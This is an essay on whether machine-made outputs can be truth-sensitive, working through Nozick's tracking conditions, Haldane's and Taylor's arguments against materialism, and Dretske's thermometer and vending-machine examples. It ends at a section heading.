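# Can a mechanically produced output be genuinely truth-sensitive?

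## What truth-sensitivity is, and why a mechanism is thought to lack it

An output, such as a printed sentence, a dial reading or a belief, is truth-sensitive if it would have been different had the truth been different. Philosophers disagree about whether a purely physical process can produce such outputs. Some argue that when a machine prints a true sentence, the sentence matches the facts either by luck or because of a designer, and that the same would be true of human beliefs if physical processes in the brain wholly produced them. Others reply that calculators, measuring instruments and brains already produce truth-sensitive outputs by physical processes.

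Much of the interest in the dispute comes from naturalism, the view that everything, including thought, belongs to nature and has natural causes. If natural causes cannot make a belief truth-sensitive, naturalists seem to have no good ground for any of their beliefs, including naturalism itself. *The Epistemological Skyhook* (Slagle 2016) collects the main versions of this objection from across the history of philosophy, including some aimed at determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, rather than at naturalism.

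### Three devices that print the same line

Imagine three devices, each of which has just printed "7 + 5 = 12" on a slip of paper.

A faulty typewriter that strikes its keys at random might print "7 + 5 = 12" on a slip of paper. If it has fifty equally likely keys, the chance of getting those ten characters in that order, including spaces, is about one in 10^17, the same as the chance of getting "7 + 5 = 13". The slip is only accidentally true, because nothing in the way the typewriter produced it explains why it is true.

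Another works like a music box. Its maker has set pins in a cylinder so that every turn of the crank strikes only the type for this one line. The truth of the slip does have an explanation here, since the maker knew the sum and set the pins to match, but that explanation lies entirely in the past. If the maker had believed that 7 and 5 make 13, the machine would run just as well and print 13 every time.

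The last device is an adding machine. Someone keys in 7 and then 5. A wheel turns seven teeth and then five more, a lever carries the ten, and the machine prints the sum. If the person keys in 6 instead of 5, the wheel turns one tooth further and the slip reads "7 + 6 = 13". (A designer stands behind the adding machine too, which is why some philosophers would class it with the music box.)

Nobody could tell from a slip alone which device printed it. Any difference between the devices must lie in their history or in what they would have printed in other circumstances.

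### Nozick's condition

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the second idea its standard form in his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In an abridged version of the text, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, lists four conditions for a person S to know that p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. S would not hold this belief if p were false.
4. S would hold this belief if p were true.

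Conditions 3 and 4 concern what would happen, and philosophers often read such sentences in terms of possible situations. On this reading, "If A were the case, B would be" is true when, among the situations where A holds, B holds in those most like the actual one. So condition 3 requires S to avoid error only in the situations that would or might arise if p were false, not in more remote ones.

Nozick later in the book tied both conditions to a method, to handle cases like the following. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was well, and she would have believed them. Without reference to a method, condition 3 implies that she does not know he is well, although she is looking straight at him. Holding the method fixed solves this, because had he been ill and had she looked at him, she would not have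 concluded by looking that he was well. For machines as well as people, the condition is then that if p were false, the system would not output p by the same method. The adding machine's method is the working of its wheels, so a clerk who would have corrected a wrong slip by hand does not help the machine meet the condition.

Nozick also considered and rejected a simpler test, that the fact should cause the belief. In his example, a man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain, and they give him the belief that he is in this situation. The belief is true, and the fact is part of its cause. It even passes condition 3, since he would not believe it outside the tank. Yet the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so Nozick says the belief is "not sensitive to the truth". It fails condition 4, because there are nearby situations in which the man is in the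 tank and the operators give him a different belief. The operators are to him roughly what the maker is to the music box, except that they can change their minds at any time, whereas the maker's work is finished.

We can use Nozick's condition to describe how an output depends on a fact without accepting it as a definition of knowledge. "Truth-tracking" can also mean something weaker than Nozick's tracking. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a paper on how language models (programs that learn from text to predict what comes next) relate to the facts, Brett Reynolds uses it for any patterned support that helps a representation to be correct.

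### Why the condition is empty for arithmetic

We can test whether an adding machine is sensitive to the truth of "7 + 5 = 12" by asking whether it would still print that if 7 + 5 were not 12. The machine passes if the conditional "if 7 + 5 were not 12, the machine would not print '7 + 5 = 12'" is true. On the usual reading, a conditional is false only if there is some possible situation in which its first half is true and its second half is false. Since 7 + 5 is 12 in every possible situation, this conditional automatically counts as true, and the adding machine passes. The music box and the typewriter pass too, because any conditional with that first half counts as true, whatever its second half is.

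Condition 4 does a little better. In nearly every situation close to the actual one, 7 + 5 is still 12 and the typewriter prints gibberish, so the typewriter fails. The music box passes, because it gives the right answer in every such situation. Together, Nozick's two conditions separate the typewriter's accidental truth from the other two cases, but they don't distinguish the music box from the adding machine. This is slightly awkward, because one of his complaints about the causal test was that it was poorly suited to mathematics.

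One repair changes the logic of "if". *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies the test to the reasons for a belief rather than to the belief itself, requiring that if p were not the case, the reasons on which S believes p would not be the case either. It then replaces the usual conditionals with ones on which an impossible supposition no longer implies everything. This may well work as logic, but someone must then say what would be the case if 7 + 5 were not 12. It is hard to see what could settle whether, for example, 7 + 6 would still be 13.

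A simpler repair is to vary the question and hold the arithmetic fixed. The answer to 7 + 5 could not have been different, but someone could have keyed in a different question. For each question q in a range Q, let r(q) be the right answer and d(q) the device's answer. The device is truth-sensitive over Q if d(q) changes as r(q) changes, and in the best case d(q) = r(q) for every q in Q.

The adding machine passes this test, since it prints 13 for 7 + 6 and 14 for 7 + 7. The music box fails. When the question is 7 + 6, the sentence on its slip is still true, but it doesn't answer the question: the last number on the slip is 12, and the right answer is 13. The typewriter also fails, because its output changes constantly but the changes have nothing to do with r(q).

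The repaired test always applies over some range of inputs. An adding machine with room for four digits may show 0000 for 9999 + 1, so it is sensitive only for sums up to 9999. The output should also stay the same when the right answer does, so 7 + 5, 5 + 7 and 8 + 4 should all give 12. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a paper on language models, similarly associates truth with stability. It draws on Nozick's later book *Invariances* (2001), which argues that objective facts stay the same across a certain class of transformations. Stability alone is not enough, though, since a music box plays the same tune whatever the facts are.

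In a borderline case, the maker cuts a hundred cylinders, one for each pair of single digits, and adds a selector that drops the right cylinder into place. This device does as well as the adding machine on those hundred sums, and it seems best to grant that it is truth-sensitive over that range. Unlike the adding machine, it can't add 10 + 3, because nobody cut a cylinder for that sum.

### Reliability, and Leibniz's clocks

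Truth-sensitivity is different from reliability, in the plain sense of a high share of true outputs. The music box's outputs are all true. A painted sign that reads "No rain today" in a desert town where rain falls on three days a year is right on 362 days out of 365, but it reads the same on the days when it rains. An output can also depend on the right answer without being true. An adding machine with a bent part that always adds one too many prints 13 for 7 + 5 and 14 for 7 + 6. Every output is false, but a user can get the right answer by subtracting one.

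Some authors use the word more broadly. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* classes his theory as a variety of reliabilism, which holds, broadly, that true beliefs amount to knowledge if a reliable mechanism generates them. The narrower sense is the useful one when the worry is about machines, because the share of true outputs can be high for reasons that have little to do with truth. *Against All Likelihood* gives a current example. The main training method for language models rewards them for making their training text likely, so a falsehood repeated a million times in that text becomes very likely even though it is still false.

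Two things can agree perfectly without affecting each other. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz illustrated this with two clocks in a postscript to a letter of 1696. He described three ways the clocks could always agree. They may influence each other, as two pendulums can when they hang from the same piece of wood. A workman may keep correcting them. Or their maker may have built both so well that they stay in agreement while each runs on its own. Leibniz believed that soul and body agree in this third way, with God as the maker, and he called this pre-established harmony.

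An observer cannot find out which explanation is correct just by watching the dials, but can learn a good deal by stopping one clock with a finger. If the clocks influence each other, the disturbance passes to the second one. If a workman is minding them, he steps in. Under pre-established harmony, the second clock keeps showing the right time, so the two dials no longer agree.

The music box is related to arithmetic as one such clock is to the other. A printed tide table is a more familiar example, and a useful one because tides, unlike sums, can turn out differently. The times in the table are correct because its compilers calculated them from the motions of the moon and sun. If a gale delays this afternoon's tide, the printed time doesn't change.

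The table does depend on the truth to some extent, since the compilers would have printed different times had the moon moved differently. But that dependence ran through the compilers and ended when they sent the table to the printer. If they watch the harbour and issue corrections, the table together with its compilers is more sensitive to the truth than the table alone. Reynolds makes a similar point in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*: whether an output is responsive to the facts is relative to the arrangement that produces, maintains and revises it, and an audit or later correction can connect the output to the facts after a delay. So the charge that a machine's output is true only by pre-established harmony is incomplete unless the speaker specifies how much of the arrangement they are counting, and at what time.

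### Haldane's challenge

The best-known modern statement of the challenge comes from the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In "When I am Dead", an essay in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927), he explained why he did not expect to survive his own death, but he still thought it very unlikely that mind is a mere by-product of matter. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he wrote, he would have no reason to suppose his beliefs true: "They may be sound chemically, but that does not make them sound logically." He would then have no reason to believe that his brain consists of atoms, which the materialist's own argument assumes.

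Haldane (1932), in *The Inequality of Man*, put the point more tightly. If opinions result from chemical processes in the brain, they are "determined by the laws of chemistry, not those of logic". Taken together, the two texts give this argument:

1. Chemical processes in a person's brain wholly produce that person's opinions.
2. The laws of chemistry settle how those processes go.
3. The laws of chemistry are not the laws of logic. So whether an opinion is true, or follows from good grounds, makes no difference to whether the person holds it.
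4. The person therefore has no reason to suppose that his or her opinions are true.
5. The opinion that step 1 is correct is among them.
6. So if step 1 is correct, nobody has a reason to believe it.

Even if every step holds, the argument supports only the claim that if materialism is true, we cannot know that it is, and not the stronger claim that materialism is false. Haldane made only the weaker claim in 1932, whereas in 1927 he had felt compelled to believe that matter does not wholly condition the mind.

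Haldane's own illustration is belief in transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ. Between about 1400 and 1550, he wrote, an ancestor whose brain lacked the chemical processes that go with this belief risked being burned. In the following century, disbelief had a similar survival value. But if the doctrine was true before the Reformation, it did not stop being true because of Luther and Calvin. This is a good example of an opinion that is not truth-sensitive, since it changed without any change in the facts. It supports step 3 less than it seems to, because it shows only that some causes of belief, such as fear of being burned, operate regardless of the truth. Looking at a sheet of paper also causes belief chemically, and the example gives no reason to think that it works in the same way.

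Haldane also imagined a "super-biochemist" building a copy of him atom for atom. On a materialist view, the copy would have all his memories, and he did not see how knowledge would then be possible. The copy would seem to remember railway journeys that it never made. So the state of a brain at one moment does not settle whether its memories are connected to the events. A materialist can accept this and reply that the connection depends on history, and that Haldane's history includes the journeys.

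Haldane withdrew the argument in 1954. Victor Reppert, a philosopher who defends a later, related argument, writes in *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023) that Haldane seems to have held a form of idealism in 1927, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. By 1940, according to Reppert, he was writing as a materialist.

The idea is much older than Haldane. Karl Popper's *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* traces it back at least to Epicurus. In the fortieth of the *Vatican Sayings* (translated by Peter Saint-Andre, 2010), Epicurus points out that someone who holds that everything happens by necessity cannot complain about an opponent who denies it, since on that view the denial also happens by necessity. Popper notes that the target here is determinism, not materialism, but he finds the same thought in both: an opinion that does not come from weighing reasons is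 not worth taking seriously. That reading is generous, because the saying is on its face about who may complain of whom, and it takes a further premise to get from there to a doubt about truth. Escaping necessity also does not help by itself. If the typewriter's keystrokes are strictly random, no earlier event fixed what it would print, but it is still the worst of the three devices.

A materialist already accepts steps 1 and 2, and step 5 is hard to dispute. The argument therefore depends on step 3, which goes from "physically caused" to "not sensitive to truth". If that step is sound, any true opinion a person holds is like the typewriter's slip or, at best, the music box's output. But the same laws of mechanics cover the music box and the adding machine, and the adding machine's output does change with the right answer. A defender of step 3 has to explain why this difference doesn't count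 against it, presumably by saying that the adding machine owes its sensitivity to its designer, or that a belief needs something more than sensitivity. The cases from stones to language models will test step 3.

### The four questions

People who say that a mechanism only "happens" to produce truths may have any of several complaints in mind. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Would the output differ if the truth did?
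2. Does more than luck explain the match?
3. Does the output mean anything apart from its users?
4. Does the system produce the output because reasons support it?

Question 1 is the test of truth-sensitivity, and its repaired form applies when the truth in question could not have been otherwise. Question 2 is an easier test. The music box passes it because its maker's knowledge explains the match, but it fails question 1.

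Question 3 is whether the output has any content that could be true. The marks "12" stand for twelve because people read them that way. Philosophers call this derived meaning, as opposed to original meaning, which needs no interpreter. If nobody had invented numerals, the adding machine's wheel could still stop at the same tooth, but the ink on the slip would be neither true nor false. Question 4 comes closest to what Haldane meant by "sound logically". It is also central to the argument from reason, C. S. Lewis's version of the challenge, according to which no belief is held for good reasons if non-rational causes wholly produce it.

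The typewriter fails all four questions. The adding machine passes questions 1 and 2 and fails question 3, and philosophers dispute whether it passes question 4. Something can pass a later question without passing all the earlier ones. Nozick discusses a man who has excellent evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford, and who concludes that someone in the office owns one. The colleague does not, but a stranger in the room does. The man's belief is true, it means something without anyone having to interpret it, and he holds it for good reasons, but he would still have held it if nobody in the office had owned a Ford.

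## Stones that spell out a true sentence

Stones on a hillside are a simpler case than the typewriter, the music box or the adding machine because they have no working parts. In *Metaphysics* (1974; first published 1963), the philosopher Richard Taylor imagines a train passenger who looks out at a stop and sees white stones on a small hillside spelling THE BRITISH RAILWAYS WELCOMES YOU TO WALES. Almost anyone would assume that somebody had put them there. Taylor grants that the pattern alone does not prove this. The stones could have rolled down one by one over several centuries and come to rest that way, and nature produces other striking shapes, such as snowflakes.

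Taylor claims that if the stones are your only reason for believing that you are entering Wales, you cannot rationally also believe that they got into that pattern accidentally. He does not claim that somebody did lay the stones, or that you are in fact entering Wales. A passenger with a good map could rationally hold both beliefs, because the stones would not be the only evidence.

Taylor uses "accidentally" to mean "as the result of the ordinary interactions of natural or physical forces". This differs from the accidental truth of the typewriter's slip and also from chance, although he sometimes writes of the stones "just happening" to end up somewhere. The difference from chance is clear in one of his variations, where the weights and shapes of the stones favour this very pattern and obstructions on the ground tend to preserve it once it forms. The pattern would then be much less surprising,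 but Taylor says it would still be no evidence that you were entering Wales.

In his other example, someone digs up a stone covered in marks that resemble an ancient alphabet. Some are obscure or worn away, but a scholar hesitantly translates them as HERE KIMON FELL LEADING A BAND OF ATHENIANS AGAINST THE FORCES OF XERXES. A geologist might attribute the marks to volcanic activity. Anyone who believes solely because of this stone that a man named Kimon died in battle nearby has to reject the geologist's explanation. The stone may be the only surviving evidence of Kimon, whereas the train passenger can look for another sign at the next station.

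Taylor credits the argument to James Kiefer, a mathematician he met only once. Kiefer (1980) says in *Objectivism and Theism* that he first found it in C. S. Lewis, who had compared trusting an undesigned brain to upsetting a milk jug and hoping that the splash would form a map of London.

### The stones in numbers

Taylor gives no probabilities, but they make his point easier to assess. Let B be "the train is at the Welsh border" and S be "the stones show this pattern", and suppose that before looking out you think B is 50% likely. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

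P(B | S) = 0.5 × P(S | B) / [0.5 × P(S | B) + 0.5 × P(S | not B)]

If only natural forces moved the stones, the pattern is very unlikely, say one in 10^60. But it is just as unlikely on a hillside in Kent as at the border, since rain and gravity work the same way in both. The two probabilities cancel, so you have learned nothing about where you are, and the probability that you are at the border stays at 0.5.

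Now suppose that railway staff laid the stones, and that the chance of their leaving this message is 0.9 at the border and 0.01 anywhere else. If the the prior probability of being at the border is 0.5, the probability given the message is 0.45 / 0.455, or about 99%.

The difference comes from the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 90 to 1 if staff arranged the stones and 1 to 1 if nature did. The improbability of the pattern itself has no bearing on what you should think about where you are, but it does affect what you should think about the stones' origin. This is why a real passenger would all but rule out natural forces and trust the sign.

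Taylor also seems to overstate his case slightly when he says that you cannot treat the stones as evidence while supposing that they "might" have come about accidentally. If, having seen the pattern, you leave a 10% chance that nature made it, you should be 0.9 × 0.989 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%, confident that you are at the border. The stones are still good evidence. Treating them as evidence conflicts with believing in a natural origin only if you are sure, or nearly sure, of that origin.

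The stones are evidence about where you are only if the way they got there depends on where the border is, and that can be true even if nobody placed them on purpose. Suppose the staff laid the same welcome to Wales at every station in Britain, so that the likelihood is 0.9 everywhere. Then you are back at 50%, even though somebody placed each stone on purpose. Now suppose that nobody laid the stones, but white quartz is far more common on the Welsh side, so that the chance of this white pattern is 9 in 10^60 at the border and 1 in 10^61 elsewhere. The ratio is again 90 to 1, and you reach 99% without any purpose. The lettering contributes nothing in this case, since a shapeless heap of white stones would be just as informative, even to a passenger who couldn't read.

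### From stones to eyes

Taylor is more interested in our senses. He accepts that natural selection may explain how eyes came to exist, and that their complexity is no proof of design. His point is that we rely on our eyes for facts about things that exist apart from them, often with nothing else to go on. Seeing something is usually reason enough to believe that it is there, and nobody infers this from the anatomy of the eye. That puts us in the position of the passenger whose only evidence is the stones. The argument then runs:

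1. We take our senses and other cognitive faculties, by themselves, to reveal truths about things other than themselves.
2. Nobody can rationally take something to reveal such truths and also believe that it had a natural, purposeless origin.
3. So nobody can rationally trust these faculties in this way and also believe that they had a natural, purposeless origin.

Taylor's challenge is about where the brain came from, whereas Haldane's was about what drives it now. Taylor says his conclusion implies almost nothing about God's attributes, and that even the word "God" may be out of place. Someone could accept the argument and respond by giving up step 1.

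Step 2 generalises from the stones, but Taylor's discussion of the stones includes an exception. He writes that naturally arranged stones would be no evidence for "anything not causally connected with themselves", so marks left by a volcano might still reveal something about the eruption. His exception for the faculties is narrower. If they had a purposeless origin, they would be guides only to what we can infer from "their own structure and arrangement". He leaves out causally connected facts here and does not explain why.

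This matters because eyes are causally connected with what they see. Light from a cat on the mat reaches the retina and sets off signals in the optic nerve. When the cat walks away, the light changes and so do the signals. Step 2, with its original exception, therefore does not cover sight.

The comparison has another weakness. On the hillside, the passenger reads the very arrangement that natural forces produced. An eye took millions of years to evolve, but its present state formed in a fraction of a second. Your belief about the cat rests on that present state, which the cat helped to produce. So even if the eye's origin was entirely purposeless, it doesn't follow that what it registers now is unconnected with the cat.

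### Kiefer's lodestone

Kiefer (1980), in *Nathaniel Branden’s Case against Theism Examined*, considers this objection. In his version of the stones, a traveller in the desert finds a stick on the ground. If a guide left it, it may show the way to an oasis, but if an eagle dropped it, it points there only by luck. His objector replies with the example of a lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock, that someone accidentally dropped near an iron mine. The objector argues that the direction it points is evidence of where the mine is because the iron affects it, and that the world affects our brains too.

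Kiefer accepts that the world influences our thoughts, but asks whether it has any "built-in tendency" to influence them towards truth. If a causal connection were enough, he says, a lunatic's judgments would be as reliable as anyone else's, and a hunch about a racehorse would be as good as careful observation, since some chain of causes links the hunch to the horse.

He is right that being part of the same causal network is too weak a requirement, but comparing likelihoods already handles his examples. The gambler would probably have had the same hunch if the horse had been lame, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1. The lodestone would have pointed another way if the mine had been elsewhere, so it has the dependence that the hunch lacks, even though nobody designed it. The same is true of the physical side of many instruments.

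Part of Kiefer's reply is aimed at followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, many of whom accepted Nathaniel Branden's argument that people whose thoughts are determined could never know whether those thoughts are true. Kiefer points out that if causal connection lets undesigned minds know whether their thoughts are true, it does the same for determined minds. This is a problem only for readers who accept Branden's argument.

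I think part of the worry remains, though the lodestone example alone doesn't show it. A traveller who knows about magnetism works out where the mine is from the way the rock points. In sight, no such traveller interprets the retinal signals, so the brain itself has to get from them to the belief that there is a cat, and not a dog, on the mat. Something has to explain why it usually gets this right. Taylor doubts that natural selection can, because our grasp of truth far exceeds what survival requires. Kiefer adds that selection favours a rabbit that runs from a fox, whatever the rabbit believes about the fox. Both are claims about evolution, and the example of the stones can't establish whether they are true.

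Kiefer also discusses a monkey that fiddles with a heap of parts and happens to assemble an exact replica of a computer built by an expert. He agrees that the two computers give equally correct answers but denies that their answers are equally "evidential". He compares the monkey's computer to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day but is never evidence of the time. He would believe the answers from the monkey's computer only because they match those from the expert's.

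The stopped clock seems a poor comparison because its hands stay where they are, whereas the replica's answers change with the question exactly as the original's do. The replica is therefore truth-sensitive over the same range as the original. The user may lack a reason to think so, but can get one by asking the machine a few hundred questions with known answers. Taylor would object that we cannot test all our own faculties this way without relying on them. That is true, but we would also have to rely on them to reach a belief in a designer. Kiefer accepts this reliance, treating the mind's competence as an axiom and asking only what follows from it.

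### Later defences

Moin's *Reconsidering Taylor's Design Argument* gives the fullest defence of Taylor's argument. Several of the critics it answers object to comparing the stones with our senses. Walter O'Briant pointed out that the words on the hillside work by convention, while the sight of his office on fire does not, since he will see it burning if he is there and his eyes are working. He argued that conventional symbols, unlike natural signs, imply a purpose. E. D. Klemke argued that we connect signs with sign-makers because we have often observed the two together, but that we have never observed anyone making senses.

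Moin replies that both critics mistake an illustration for an argument from analogy, which Taylor had expressly said he was not giving. The stones only accustom the reader to a way of thinking, and the argument itself is that if you trust your faculties to reveal an independent world, you must believe that they had a purposeful origin. This correction is fair, but it means that step 2 needs support from something other than the stones, and Moin offers little beyond its plausibility and some cases in which false beliefs help survival. Moin also grants that answering the objections does not make the argument sound.

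A related defence relies on the difference between inferring and reading. Peck (2004), in *Design Arguments for the Existence of God*, imagines a driver who finds rocks strewn across a mountain road and infers that the area is prone to rock falls. This inference is rational even though nobody placed the rocks. Peck says the welcome to Wales is different because the passenger reads the message rather than inferring it from soil erosion or weathering. Likewise, we don't infer what we see from the history of our eyes. This describes perception well enough, but whether the optic signals depend on the cat is a fact about the cat, the light and the eye, and making an inference doesn't change it. Peck also concedes that the argument only exposes an inconsistency between beliefs and doesn't prove that our eyes are trustworthy.

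Feser (2022), in *Taylor on cognition, teleology, and God*, takes the argument to be about meaning. On this reading, stones that rolled into place would be no message at all, rather than an unreliable one, and the same would go for thoughts with a purposeless origin. A reader objected that a crater on the moon has a purposeless origin and still "says" that a meteor struck there. Feser answered that we can infer an impact from a crater without the crater having any content of its own. If it had content as a sentence does, we could ask what language it was in, and nobody would have needed scientific research to find out what made it.

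That answer seems right to me, but it narrows what the stones can show. The crater is strong evidence of an impact, though no purpose produced it. So on Feser's reading, the stones bear on whether an output means anything apart from its users, and no longer on whether it would differ if the truth did. The stones are also an odd model for thoughts, because any meaning they have is derived from the person who arranged them and is lost without that person. A naturalist would dispute that thoughts get their meaning in the same way.

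### Whether the connection needs a purpose

Even writers who agree with Taylor about the stones differ on what sort of purpose the argument requires. The philosopher William Vallicella restates it with cairns, the piles of rocks that mark a hiking trail, and agrees that nobody can rationally follow them while believing that an earthquake stacked them. But he doesn't think this proves that God exists. Following Thomas Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos*, he suggests that nature might itself aim at certain outcomes without any conscious mind. An earlier defence, *A realistic argument for belief in the existence of God* (Creel, 1979), ties trust in our faculties to a God who designed them. Moin considers this stronger than the argument warrants, but endorses Creel's observation that a purpose can work through natural laws. If so, explaining how eyes arose through natural laws would not by itself show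 that they had no purpose.

A purpose isn't sufficient anyway. Kiefer admits that a guide may lie about the way to the oasis, so he argues only that a mind produced by accident is incompetent, not that a designed one is competent. He also asks who designed the designer. An endless series of designers would not help, he says, just as a claim about life on Mars gains no support from being passed down an infinite line of professors who each took it on trust. He ends with a timeless designer for whom "this is true" and "the designer believes this" are equivalent, so the match between its beliefs and the facts no longer comes from anyone arranging it.

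The example of the stones shows that an output is worthless as evidence of a fact if its origin is unconnected with that fact, even if the output is a well-formed, true sentence. On the hillside, the staff's knowledge of the border provides the connection, and for the lodestone, the iron provides it. The example doesn't settle whether a belief can have this kind of connection without a purpose somewhere behind it.

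## A thermometer and a vending machine

The stones' connection to the border depended on the staff who laid them, and it ended when the staff walked away. A mercury thermometer stays connected to the temperature for as long as it works, so it is about the simplest device that passes the first of the four questions.

When a room warms up, the air heats the thermometer's glass bulb, which heats the mercury inside. Mercury expands by about 0.018% for each degree Celsius, several times as much as glass does, so some of it moves up the narrow tube. If the bulb holds a quarter of a cubic centimetre and the tube is 0.16 millimetres wide, the column climbs about 2 millimetres per degree. The maker has printed "20" beside the height the column reaches at 20 °C. If the room were at 22 °C instead, the column would stand about 4 millimetres higher, beside "22".

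Temperatures, unlike sums, could have been different, so this test works for the thermometer without modification. However, the thermometer has a limited range, since mercury freezes at about −39 °C. It also takes a minute or two to register the change after someone opens a window, and in direct sunlight it shows the temperature of its own bulb, which is warmer than the air.

A stopped clock has no such chain behind it. Cambridge University Press retells an example from Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948), in which you walk past a wall clock, see that it shows 9:12 and believe that it is 9:12. You are right, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. OpenStax's *Knowledge* connects this example with the saying that a stopped clock is right twice a day. You had a decent reason for your belief, since most wall clocks work, but at 9:20 the same glance would have given you the same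 belief, so your belief fails Nozick's condition. Cases like this are usually associated with Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief may not be knowledge. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) traces that debate back to British philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s, including Russell.

A running clock does much better than a stopped one, but it is less like a thermometer than it looks, because the time of day doesn't act on a quartz movement. Someone set the clock, and it has stayed in agreement with the time since then, as Leibniz's two clocks stay in agreement with each other. When the official time moves forward an hour in spring, the quartz clock is an hour slow until someone changes it. A clock that receives a radio time signal corrects itself.

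### Armstrong's comparison and Dretske's condition

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), the Australian philosopher David Armstrong used the thermometer as a model of knowledge that people do not infer from anything, such as when someone walks into a kitchen and feels that it is hot. Armstrong held that such a belief is knowledge if a law of nature connects it to the fact, so that a person like that, in that situation, would have the belief only if it were true. A law connects a good thermometer's reading to the temperature in the same way. A broken thermometer may happen to show the right temperature, but no law connects its reading to the temperature.

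On this view, people can know something without being able to say anything in its favour. Philosophers call this externalism because facts outside a person's perspective can make the difference between knowledge and a lucky guess. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* point out that the connection with the truth then needs no reflection, which makes it tempting to credit machines with that connection too.

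The American philosopher Fred Dretske put a similar idea in terms of probability in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes it certain that there is some. The probability has to reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. If two rooms are both at 72 °F, a thermometer in one carries no information about the temperature of the other, because it would have shown 72 °F however warm or cold the other room was.

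Under the second half of the definition, no signal can carry the information that 7 + 5 = 12, because the probability of that sum being correct is already 1 before any signal arrives. No device can therefore meet this condition for that sum, although every device met Nozick's third condition. Dretske avoids the difficulty by restricting his account of knowledge to facts that could have been otherwise and that someone perceives.

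He gives three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a room is warm (0.91) and the information that it is damp (0.91), but not that it is warm and damp, which might have a probability of only 0.82. Errors would also accumulate along a chain of signals. If each of ten links passes on the right result with a probability of 0.91, and a fault in any link spoils it, the last signal is right only 39% of the time. Finally, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If you draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red.

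One objection is that nothing real reaches a probability of 1. The spring in a pressure gauge might weaken, or a prankster might tamper with the wires. Dretske replies that measuring anything means holding some conditions fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. He compares this with calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

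Robert Brandom's *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* shows that whether someone counts as reliable can depend on the area we choose to consider. In an example he takes from Alvin Goldman, a man looks at the only real barn in a county that also has 999 convincing barn facades. He is a poor judge of barns in that county. But if the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, he is a good judge in the state as a whole, and if facades are the norm in the rest of the country, he is a poor judge in the country as a whole. Brandom concludes that the physical facts alone do not settle which area counts, so they do not settle whether the man is reliable.

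Despite this difficulty, the thermometer's dependence on temperature is not a matter of opinion. Once someone has specified the range of conditions, whether the column follows the temperature across that range is a physical fact. The adding machine was also truth-sensitive only over a specified range.

### When every reading is false

Suppose the paper scale slips inside a thermometer, so that "23" now sits where "20" should be. Every reading is false, because it is three degrees too high, but the readings still rise and fall with the temperature. A user who knows about the slip can correct them, as with the bent adding machine. Someone who doesn't know can still tell that the room has warmed by two degrees since breakfast, because both readings are off by the same amount.

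The same point holds even if the manufacturer prints the numbers on the scale in random order, using each one once. The thermometer might then show 61 at 20 °C and 5 at 21 °C. Even the differences between readings would be useless, but anyone with a conversion chart could recover every temperature. By Dretske's definition, a reading of 61 carries the information that the room is at 20 °C. It does not carry the information that the room is at 61 °C, because a signal can only carry information that is true.

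So the information in a reading can differ from its meaning. The mercury and the glass determine the information, while the printed numerals and our habit of reading them as degrees determine the meaning. The thermometer passes question 1 even with a scrambled scale, because its output still depends on the temperature. It fails question 3 with any scale.

### What a vending machine responds to

A thermometer responds to temperature, which is what its readings are about. Dretske raised a doubt about minds using a vending machine, which doesn't respond in this way.

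A vending machine that takes American quarters checks the size and weight of each coin. A quarter is 24.26 millimetres across and weighs 5.67 grams. It is worth 25 cents because of facts the machine doesn't check, such as who issued it and what shops will accept. A slug (a worthless metal disc) of the right size and weight buys the same drink. If the government withdrew the quarter, the machine would go on selling drinks for worthless coins. In ordinary use it does reject most things that aren't quarters, but only because things of that size and weight are usually worth 25 cents.

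Many philosophers think of beliefs as causes of behaviour in much the way that coins are causes of a drink's coming out. Dretske's worry is where this comparison leads:

1. What a brain state means depends on its relations to other things, as a coin's value does.
2. What a brain state causes depends on its physical properties in the brain, such as which neurons are firing.
3. So what a brain state means makes no difference to what it causes.

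*Dretske and the causality of reasons* discusses another of Dretske's examples, a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would still have broken if they had meant something else. If beliefs are like this, their meaning plays no part in explaining their effects, as Dretske explains in a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*. This is a more precise version of Haldane's complaint that the laws of chemistry are not the laws of logic.

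The vending machine also shows how hard it is to say what an internal state means. In a passage that Rutgers reproduces, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a machine that enters a state Q when it accepts either a quarter or a good slug. We say that Q means "quarter" and that the slug causes a mistake. But Q could equally mean "quarter or good slug", in which case there is no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the general problem as separating the causes that give a state its content from those that don't. The vending machine's owner settles what Q means by intending it to detect quarters, so Q has only derived meaning.

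According to Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Dretske claimed in "Machines and the Mental" that people can respond to the meaning of symbols, whereas animals and machines respond only to the symbols. Beckermann objects that a symbol's meaning is not one of its causal properties even when a person reads it, so any effect must come from some fact about the reader. This seems right, so if people differ from vending machines, the difference has to lie in how they came to respond as they do.

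### Triggering causes and structuring causes

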